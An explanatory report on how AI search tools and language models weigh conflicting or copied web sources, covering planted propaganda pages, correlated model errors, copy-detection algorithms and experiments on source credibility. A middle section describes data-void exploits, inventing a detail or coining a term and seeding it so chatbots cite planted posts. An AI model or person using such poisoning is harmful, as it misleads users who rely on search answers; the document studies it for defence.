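The best-known case of planted pages is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported in 2025 that Russian disinformation had entered Western AI systems. It also audits chatbots regularly. After one audit of 11 models, NewsGuard concluded that live web access had made chatbots more likely to cite unreliable sources, according to Pieuvre, a French-language news site. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because its ratings are one possible remedy.

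Vykopal and colleagues tested four assistants on claims that included twenty from Russian disinformation campaigns about the war in Ukraine. When asked about these twenty, the assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times, and roughly three quarters of those citations were to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. If each of the study's five topics received a similar number of citations, that is about 2% of the citations on the war. Since the researchers started from known false claims, people asking ordinary questions about the war would probably see such sites less often.

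The two main explanations for why chatbots cite these pages are volume and data voids. The network may publish so much that its pages crowd out better ones, or there may be so few reliable pages on a question (a data void) that the search system returns whatever exists. If volume alone were enough, chatbots should often cite planted pages even on well-covered subjects, but if data voids matter more, they should cite them mainly on obscure ones.

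The 2% figure fits the second explanation better, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim in the test. Fact-checking sites received between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations. Qwen Chat and Perplexity also cited credible sites least often on local claims, where good sources are harder to find. But because the test included only fact-checked claims, it can't show how much worse the assistants would do in a true data void.

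### Questions with few reliable pages

Planted web pages, like planted training documents, probably matter most on obscure subjects, where few genuine pages compete with them. Their effect also depends on how the search tool ranks pages. Good ranking could keep planted pages out of an answer, but pages written to rank well could displace genuine ones.

A planter can also create a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes two ways. The first is to attach an invented detail to a real recent event, for example by claiming that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. The second is to coin a term, such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", and publish a definition. No reliable page can contradict the definition yet, because nobody else has used the term. In both cases, the planter then spreads the detail or term on social media or at the event so that people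 ask a chatbot about it.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested how easily planted posts get into AI search answers. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, places and an abstract concept, and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They had already identified these three sites as the most effective places to publish. They then asked ten AI search tools three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers.

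About 35% of the 210 answers about the invented concept cited a planted post or repeated its content, and six of the ten tools did so at least once. Doubao and Yuanbao, two Chinese chatbots, and Perplexity cited the planted posts most widely across the topics, while DeepSeek never cited one. The posts planted for one topic had no effect, apparently because the tools misread the topic's name and searched for something else.

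These results are worse for some tools than for others. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but that the other topics mostly failed. Two of the three publishing sites are Chinese, which could explain some of the difference. The experiment counted a topic as a success if a single answer cited or repeated a post, so a high success rate doesn't mean that most users would get such an answer.

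Every question in this experiment was about something that didn't exist, so the planted posts had no direct competition. The experiment shows how quickly a few posts can fill a data void, but not whether they could displace good pages on an established subject. A tool could protect users by telling them it found only one recent source, or by declining to answer.

Data voids can also arise where reliable pages exist but a tool can't use them. Many sites now block AI crawlers, and Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites do so more often than sites that publish misinformation. Australia's ADM+S research centre warned that the internet company Cloudflare's plan to block AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising could remove up to 30% of the world's top sites from Google's AI Overviews. A search tool may then cite a poor page on a well-covered subject because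 better publishers have blocked it.

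## How much a report should count when sources may share an origin

When five retrieved pages give the same year for a bridge's opening, they may be five separate pieces of evidence or one piece repeated. Whether a reader should believe the claim can depend on which they are.

### Five reports of one claim

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a report on a claim. In its odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

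where *H* is the claim and *E* the report. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the report is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a claim initially has a 20% probability of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. One report raises the odds to 1, a probability of 50%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4 five times, giving 0.25 × 1,024 = 256, a probability of 99.6%.

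If the other four reports are copies of the first, they would appear whether the claim was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The probability that the claim is true stays at 50%.

Usually a reader can't tell which pages are copies. Suppose an independent source asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and each report after the first has a 0.75 chance of being a copy of it. If the first report asserts the claim, a later one does so with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if the claim is true, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.19, so four such later reports would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to about 66%. Counting each as a quarter of an independent report would give 80%, which is too high because copies always agree with the first report and independent sources sometimes don't, so a report that agrees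 is more likely to be a copy.

False reports do spread this way. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that language models can make the same mistake as human readers with copies of news reports.

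The philosopher Alvin Goldman showed in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to follow the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who follows the first person 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, adds no evidence, and neither does someone who always follows.

Some copiers check what they repeat. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that their agreement should count, and Goldman's condition allows for this. If each of the four copying sites would repeat a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, each repetition multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and the four together raise its probability to 84%. Coady goes further in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not always true.

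Sources can also be dependent when nobody has copied anything. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who determine a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person who uses its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them correctly. If the millions say male and the one says female, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because one strut-watcher's answer predicts those of all the other strut-watchers. A thousand publishers who ask the same language model the same question may be in a similar position to the strut-watchers.

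### Lower accuracy and shared errors

Machine text might deserve less weight because its claims may be wrong more often, or because many pages may share the errors of a few models. The example shows how different the effects of these two problems are. In it, a less accurate source asserts the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

| Sources | After one page | After five agreeing pages |
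|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy, independent | 50% | 99.6% |
| Lower accuracy, independent | 37% | 94.5% |
| Original accuracy, all from one origin | 50% | 50% |
| Lower accuracy, all from one origin | 37% | 37% |

Lower accuracy makes each page weaker evidence, but many independent pages can make up for it. When five pages share an origin, one counts in full and the other four add no evidence. There is too little evidence to settle whether machine-written pages are less accurate, but the case for discounting their agreement doesn't depend on that.

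To handle shared errors, it is better to group pages that probably share an origin and limit the weight of each group than to reduce the weight of every machine-written page. With a uniform reduction, each page would need a fifth of its normal weight (in log odds) for five copies to count as one report. A machine-written page that was the only source would then raise the probability of the claim from 20% to just 25%, instead of 50%.

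### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which probably explains part of the excess. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

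Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.56. For *n* judges, the effective number of independent ones is

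$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which is 1.4 for these three. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5.

The effective number measures how much independent information a group has, not how often the group is right. On the same 400 questions, a majority vote of the three stronger models was right 93% of the time, while a vote of the ten weaker judges was right 60% (counting ties as wrong).

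Shared errors also appear in other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), rough numerical estimates from different small models correlated so strongly that 30 estimates counted as about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model was right.

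Those tests gave models questions with a fixed answer format. Errors can differ more when models write freely. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to software components that don't exist. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions.

How much models' errors overlap also depends on which models one compares. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 within a cluster of other models. The developer's name is a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

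None of these studies measured errors on published web pages. They gave every model the same task, whereas publishers use different prompts, supply different sources and edit the results. Pages written with the same model may therefore share fewer errors than the tests suggest, unless their publishers ask similar questions and rely on what the model learned in training.

Even a model that works from documents can repeat its own misreadings. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language model read invented documents and report an estimate from each. When 32 reports came from one document, a program that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single report. The errors in repeated readings correlated at 0.72, so rereading helped only up to a limit.

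Bara also proves that it is generally impossible to tell from the text of a set of reports whether they are copies or independent confirmations, because both can produce the same words. When a program grouped similar reports, the number of groups changed by 1.4 when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of underlying documents changed fourfold.

### Estimating reliability and copying together

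Records of many claims can reveal more than the wording of one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), start from the observation that two sources can easily agree on the truth without copying, but seldom make the same mistake by chance. In odds form, their formula for whether one of two sources copies from the other is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}$$

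Here α is the initial probability of copying, ε the error rate, *c* the share of a copier's values that it copies, and *n* the number of possible wrong values. The sources share *k<sub>t</sub>* true values and *k<sub>f</sub>* false ones, and differ on *k<sub>d</sub>*. With an error rate of 20%, a copying rate of 80% and 100 possible wrong values, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value by about 400, and each difference by 0.2.

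Using the formula requires knowing which values are true, and finding the true values requires knowing who copied. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two. The paper's example has five sources that list where five database researchers work:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
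| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied Source 3, with some changes, so a simple majority gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. One round of the algorithm works as follows:

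1. It estimates copying from how many values each pair shares, since it doesn't yet know which are true. The probability is 99% for each pair among Sources 3, 4 and 5, and 87% for Sources 1 and 2.
2. It counts votes, reducing each later vote by the chance that the source copied it. For Halevy, Google gets 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87), or about 1.30. Washington gets 1 + 0.21 + 0.04, or 1.25.
3. It picks the value with the most votes for each researcher. This corrects Halevy and DeWitt, but BEA still wins for Carey.
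4. It re-estimates copying using those answers. Sources 1 and 2 now share only values that it considers true, so their probability of copying falls to 18%. In the next count, Google's total rises to 1.85.

A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight. Source 1 gains weight with each round, and in the fourth round the method selects UC Irvine for Carey. The final accuracy estimates for the five sources are 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true values of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

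Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Simple voting was right for 71%, weighting by accuracy alone for 79%, accounting for copying alone for 83%, and doing both for 87%. But in a simulation with many copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than simple voting, because a source that others copy gets credit for their agreement.

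The method can also resist some deliberate falsification. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, a thousand coordinated sources couldn't get a single false value accepted when 999 of them exactly copied the other, even if that one was accurate about everything else. But four sources were enough when the copiers took only about 80% of their other values from the accurate source and picked the rest at random, which made the copying harder to detect. Falsifying five values this way took more than 700 sources. A network of sites that mostly reprints accurate news, with enough differences to hide the copying, could therefore be most dangerous when it plants a single false claim.

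At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied a similar idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple claims from more than two billion pages. Their algorithm started by rating every source 80% accurate. It then estimated which claims were true, used the results to update each source's rating, and repeated these two steps. It estimated the extraction programs' errors separately, to avoid lowering a site's rating because of a program's mistakes. The algorithm did not detect copying, which nobody had managed to do across billions of sources.

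### When most sources share an error

The same alternation can make sources look reliable because they share an error. Suppose two travel sites say the bridge opened in 1931, and the archive correctly says 1932. All three start at 80% accuracy, and there are ten possible wrong years. Under the accuracy formula that both papers use, each statement multiplies the weight of its year by 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. The year 1931 gets a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, while 1932 gets 40 and the nine other wrong years get 1 each. The wrong year therefore has a probability of 97%, and the right one 2.4%.

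If the travel sites share errors like this on every question, the archive's estimated accuracy falls to 2.4% after one round. From then on, the algorithm would count the archive's support for a claim as evidence against it.

Copy detection can't reliably prevent this, because a shared mistake looks suspicious only after the algorithm has identified it as a mistake. The 2009 method assumes that each independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. Pages by different language models could break that assumption by repeating the same misconception, and they may look independent because they differ on other facts. If the algorithm does identify their shared answers as wrong, it may label the pages as copies. Although the pages didn't copy each other, the label would still be useful for weighing them, because their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement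 between independent sources.

A set of known answers can provide a way to check sources without relying on the sources themselves. The main Knowledge-Based Trust model had about half the error when its initial estimates of source accuracy were based on Freebase, a large database of facts, although Freebase also supplied most of the test answers. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted set to find mistakes that models share.

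### Three positions on machine text

One position is to judge the content and ignore who wrote it. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a general version of this, arguing that an author's standing matters much less once a reader can assess the argument. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* similarly recommends that readers decide how far to trust each claim by how well it fits what they already know. Evidence for a claim bears directly on its truth, while a byline is only a clue and is easy to fake. But this approach works best for readers who already know the subject and so need the least help. Goldman points out that much of an expert's argument rests on statements a novice can't check, and a reader can't tell from a sentence about an obscure bridge whether the year it gives is right.

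Others discount text simply because a machine wrote it. Drayson and colleagues' reweighting method does this, though they designed it to prevent model collapse, not to judge truth. *AI as a Partner* argues that a model's fluent, confident prose looks trustworthy whether or not it is, which is a reason for extra caution. Readers who normally take clear writing as a sign of competence should not do so with machine text.

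A better argument for discounting machine-written pages is that they may share errors. When a reader knows nothing else about five pages, learning that they are machine-written makes their agreement weaker evidence. This justifies counting them partly as a group, but not assuming that a single machine-written page is wrong. A penalty on all machine-written pages would also fall on careful publishers who use a model to write up their own records, and would give them a reason to hide the model's use.

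Goldman lists evidence a novice can use to choose between experts, including their past record, their interests, what other experts think of them, and whether those experts reached their views independently. This list applies to human and machine text alike. To illustrate interests, he cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the Bayesian example, a source's record and interests help a reader estimate the 0.8 and 0.2, and its independence determines how many times to multiply.

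*Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies to AI systems a method from Islamic scholarship that grades everyone who passed on a saying. A claim gets a higher grade, up to a limit, if several chains with no narrator in common support it, and at least one chain must be good enough by itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about where it came from and which sources depend on each other. The main difficulty is that many pages don't supply this information.

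**Do records favour institutions?** One objection to this approach is that it could silence accurate individuals. For example, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's search score by a reliability value based on its source type. This reduced the retrieval of bad pages in a test with 120 health documents, but such a rule can also lower the rank of a patient's accurate blog because of its source type. Goldman mentions a related concern among feminist philosophers that a field that excludes some viewpoints may miss evidence as a result.

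A source's record of accuracy is different from its prestige. Google's researchers checked 100 websites with high Knowledge-Based Trust scores and considered 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ranking by links would have missed most of them. In the bookstore test, a vote among only the ten most copied stores, many of them large, was right for 58% of books.

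Counting independent sources instead of the number of reports also gives individuals more weight against institutions that repeat the same report. In the running example, five institutions that copy one report together raise the claim's probability from 20% to 50%. A denial from one independent individual who is as reliable as the original source lowers it back to 20%.

This answers the objection only for people with a track record. Google's method could extract at least five facts from about 119 million pages, roughly 6% of the total. Someone who has published one careful page would have no score. A system that treats a missing record as a bad one still favours institutions. A fairer system would start unknown writers at the average accuracy of comparable newcomers, then raise or lower that score based on the evidence they cite.

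### When authorship adds nothing

*Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates how one fact can make another irrelevant. A sprinkler runs on 10% of nights, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Knowing that it is night helps predict whether the pavement is slippery only until one knows whether the sprinkler is on.

A publisher's record can make authorship irrelevant in the same way. Suppose a careful publisher and a careless one each put out 1,000 pages. The careful one uses a language model to write 200 of its pages, and the careless one uses a model for 800. Each publisher checks its machine-written pages the same way it checks its human-written ones.

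| Share of pages that are accurate | Careful publisher | Careless publisher | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Machine-written | 95% | 60% | 67% |

A reader who doesn't know which publisher a page came from should trust the human-written pages more, because they are more likely to come from the careful publisher. Once the reader knows the publisher, knowing who wrote the page adds nothing about its accuracy, so a penalty on machine text would wrongly lower 200 good pages and spare 200 poor ones. Visokay and colleagues found a connection between machine text and less-linked websites, which could produce a similar difference across the web.

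Knowing the sources of two pages can show whether they are independent evidence, even if we don't know who wrote them. If both faithfully summarise the same archive entry, they count as one piece of evidence, whether people or models wrote them. If neither page gives its sources, it helps to know that the same model wrote both, because they may share its errors.

A publisher's record is useful only if it applies to the pages in question. A newspaper that earned its record with human reporters and then switched to unreviewed machine text could have a very different error rate. Knowing which sources each publisher used isn't always enough either, because two publishers could use the same model to summarise different documents, and the model could misread both in similar ways. Knowing who or what wrote the pages therefore remains useful until someone compares them with their sources.

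## How models weigh documents that disagree

An AI search tool could use an algorithm like Dong and colleagues' to estimate how accurate sources are and whether they copy each other, but these tools usually leave the weighing to the language model. Researchers study how models weigh sources by giving them documents that contradict each other and changing one thing at a time, such as the named source or the number of copies.

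### Which kinds of source models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, two tables might place a fictional company's headquarters in different towns. Because the company doesn't exist, the model can't know the answer from its training.

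The model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to A, first with no sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The model's preference for A's source over B's is the difference:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers averaged the results over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour one position.

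The combined ranking of the 13 models put government agencies first, followed by newspapers, named people and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model preferred a table attributed to any of these sources to one marked as having no source. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also had more influence, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

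Since the sources were invented and had no record of accuracy, the ranking shows which types of source models favor. A model could follow it perfectly and still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one, a task that Ashkinaze and colleagues found models do badly. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" to the tables without sources, which gave no basis for choosing an answer, eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability of less than 10%.

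### What repetition does to the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overcome these preferences. They set a government agency against social media users in three ways, and measured how far each one moved the models compared with a single table on each side:

| What the model saw from social media | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.90 points |
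| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.04 points |
| One table attributed to two accounts | 6.17 points |

Every model sided with social media over the government when it saw two social media tables, whether they came from different accounts or the same one. When a single table was attributed to two accounts, the models still preferred the government.

These models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. A model that counted sources would instead ignore a second copy from the same account, and would give a claim from two accounts the same weight whether it appeared in one table or two. Telling these models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened its effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

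A page can gain weight without being copied if its text is split into several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effect kept the same direction when the researchers matched the length and layout of the inputs. Search tools often divide long pages into extracts, so the way they divide a page can change how much it counts.

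Repetition mattered much less in *What Counts as Evidence?*, an October 2026 study in which the prompt stated which original observation each report came from. Repeating a report moved the choices of the open model Qwen3.5-27B by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report moved them by 5.7. Basing the second speaker's report on a separate observation moved them by a further 58.7. This is much closer to how a reader should treat copies. The models were newer than most of Schuster's and were told more clearly where the reports came from, so it's hard to say which of these explains the smaller effect of repetition.

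### Two remedies for repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer whether or not a table appears twice. They used two copies of the model, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that learns from it. The student's training loss is

$$L = \lambda\, D\big(t(U), s(U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D\big(t(U), s(R)\big)$$

where *U* is a prompt without repetition, *R* the same prompt with one table repeated, and *t* and *s* the teacher's and student's answer probabilities. *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's normal answers close to the teacher's, and the second penalises any change caused by the repeated table. With λ at 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first. Nobody has to tell the model which source is right.

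The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pairs that named newspapers and people, then tested it on government and social media sources. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When the repeated table had no source and the other came from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table when neither table was repeated also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

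This result is promising, but it comes from one small model that read tidy tables and chose between two answers. After training, the model also treated two tables from different accounts more like one table attributed to both. That is right if the second account copied the first, but it could give too little weight to a second source that observed the same thing independently.

Liu and colleagues change the input instead of the model. Before the model answers, a program groups records by origin, deletes exact copies within each group, keeps any details that differ and passes on one record per group. Extra copies never reach the input, so they have no effect on any model. But the program needs another system to work out which pages share an origin, and the loss from merging separate sources shows how much harm a wrong grouping can do.

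### Crediting impossible statistics

A page can also gain influence by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates and someone asked an AI model for its own estimate. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on questions about business, marketing and public health. In the key comparisons, they changed only how one analyst presented a figure that the other sources disagreed with.

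In one thread, an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size would normally give a margin of about 1.7 percentage points on either side. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

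where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's figure and *c* the average of the other sources. It is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst.

Adding valid statistics to a description of the analyst's method increased the analyst's influence on the models, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. However, a technical description of a method that didn't suit the question gave the analyst hardly more influence than a figure alone.

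When the researchers showed the models the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models named the exact problem with the confidence interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five models identified the implausibly high correlation in the public health claim in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The marketing claim had a *p*-value too small for the number of regions in the study, and no model identified this in more than 23% of reviews. The evidence that models fail to use an ability they have is therefore strong for the confidence interval but weak for the marketing claim, where they mostly lacked the ability.

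Five of the models showed their reasoning. In the business threads, they questioned the analyst's impossibly narrow interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those. In one thread, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

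The problem also appeared in the internal activations of two open models. A simple classifier could usually tell from these activations whether a claim's statistics were valid when the claim stood alone, but it did little better than chance when the claim was part of a thread.

### Whether instructions make models more selective

Pradhan and Goley also tried one prompt that told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and another that gave them a checklist of the exact checks needed. They conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less.

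The sizes of the changes don't fully support this. What matters is selectivity, meaning how much more a model relies on sound evidence than on unsound evidence. Here that is the analyst's influence with valid statistics minus the influence with impossible ones. Each cell below gives the influence with impossible statistics, then with valid ones, and the difference in brackets:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the checklist |
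|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 (0.01) | 0.43, 0.63 (0.20) | 0.28, 0.50 (0.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 (0.08) | 0.49, 0.55 (0.06) | 0.19, 0.42 (0.23) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 (0.01) | 0.35, 0.37 (0.02) | 0.38, 0.52 (0.14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 (0.10) | 0.29, 0.43 (0.14) | 0.26, 0.54 (0.28) |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65, 0.71 (0.06) | 0.46, 0.55 (0.09) | 0.70, 0.81 (0.11) |
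| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.24 (0.00) | 0.20, 0.20 (0.00) | 0.36, 0.48 (0.12) |

The checklist made all six models more selective. With GPT-5.4, it removed nearly half of the influence of impossible statistics and only 7% of the influence of valid ones. For Haiku, OLMo and Qwen, the difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew mainly because the valid ones gained influence, so the checklist did little or nothing to protect these models from the impossible ones.

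Pradhan and Goley point out that a checklist of this kind is also unrealistic, because someone has to know the error in advance. The more general instruction clearly helped only Opus 4.5. Instructions can therefore make some models more selective, but they also reduce the influence of sound evidence somewhat. A developer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

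### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Models also fail to act on what they know about sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. The models in the test saw a web address or other source label with each document, and a warning to disregard untrustworthy ones. They had three tasks:

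1. **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should decline to give one.
2. **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should use the reliable one.
3. **Filtering.** The model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that only the unreliable document says.

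The error rates varied with the pair of sources:

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a dubious source | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Resolving a contradiction | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Filtering | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

All of these except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but in these figures they do consistently better only on contradictions. On the first task, o3 and o4-mini copied the dubious source about as often as GPT-4o. On filtering, o3 did worse than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources.

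All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, but they didn't always apply that judgment. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the fan fiction in its summary. Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer in 38 of 195 comparisons was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables.

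Some errors in the SMeL Test are less serious than they sound. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed to give Reuters' version in 24% of cases, mostly because it answered "I don't know" (22% of cases). When the researchers asked it to explain, it usually identified Reuters as the more trustworthy source. Declining to answer may be too cautious, but it does less harm than repeating the unreliable site's version.

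These models date from 2025 or earlier. *What Counts as Evidence?* tested whether 13 models, including several from 2026, use a source's track record when it is given in the prompt. Two sources disagreed, and the prompt showed that one had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the models' choices changed.

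| Model | Identified the better source | Shift when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

If only the two reported answers are possible, the answer from a source that is right 7 times in 8 is favored 7 to 1 over the answer from a source that is right half the time. A model that picks the more likely answer should therefore always choose the better source's answer, and switch when the sources' track records are swapped. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source almost every time, but its answers didn't depend at all on which source was better.

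A model that acts on one clue may not act on the others. In one part of the test, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by only 0.7 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a shared one. In another part, which arranged the reports differently, the same change shifted its choices by 42.3 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the sources' records, but its choices shifted by 55.0 points in the first part.

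The study also changed how the prompt presented the evidence to three Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. A smaller model with nine billion parameters hardly responded to the records under any condition.

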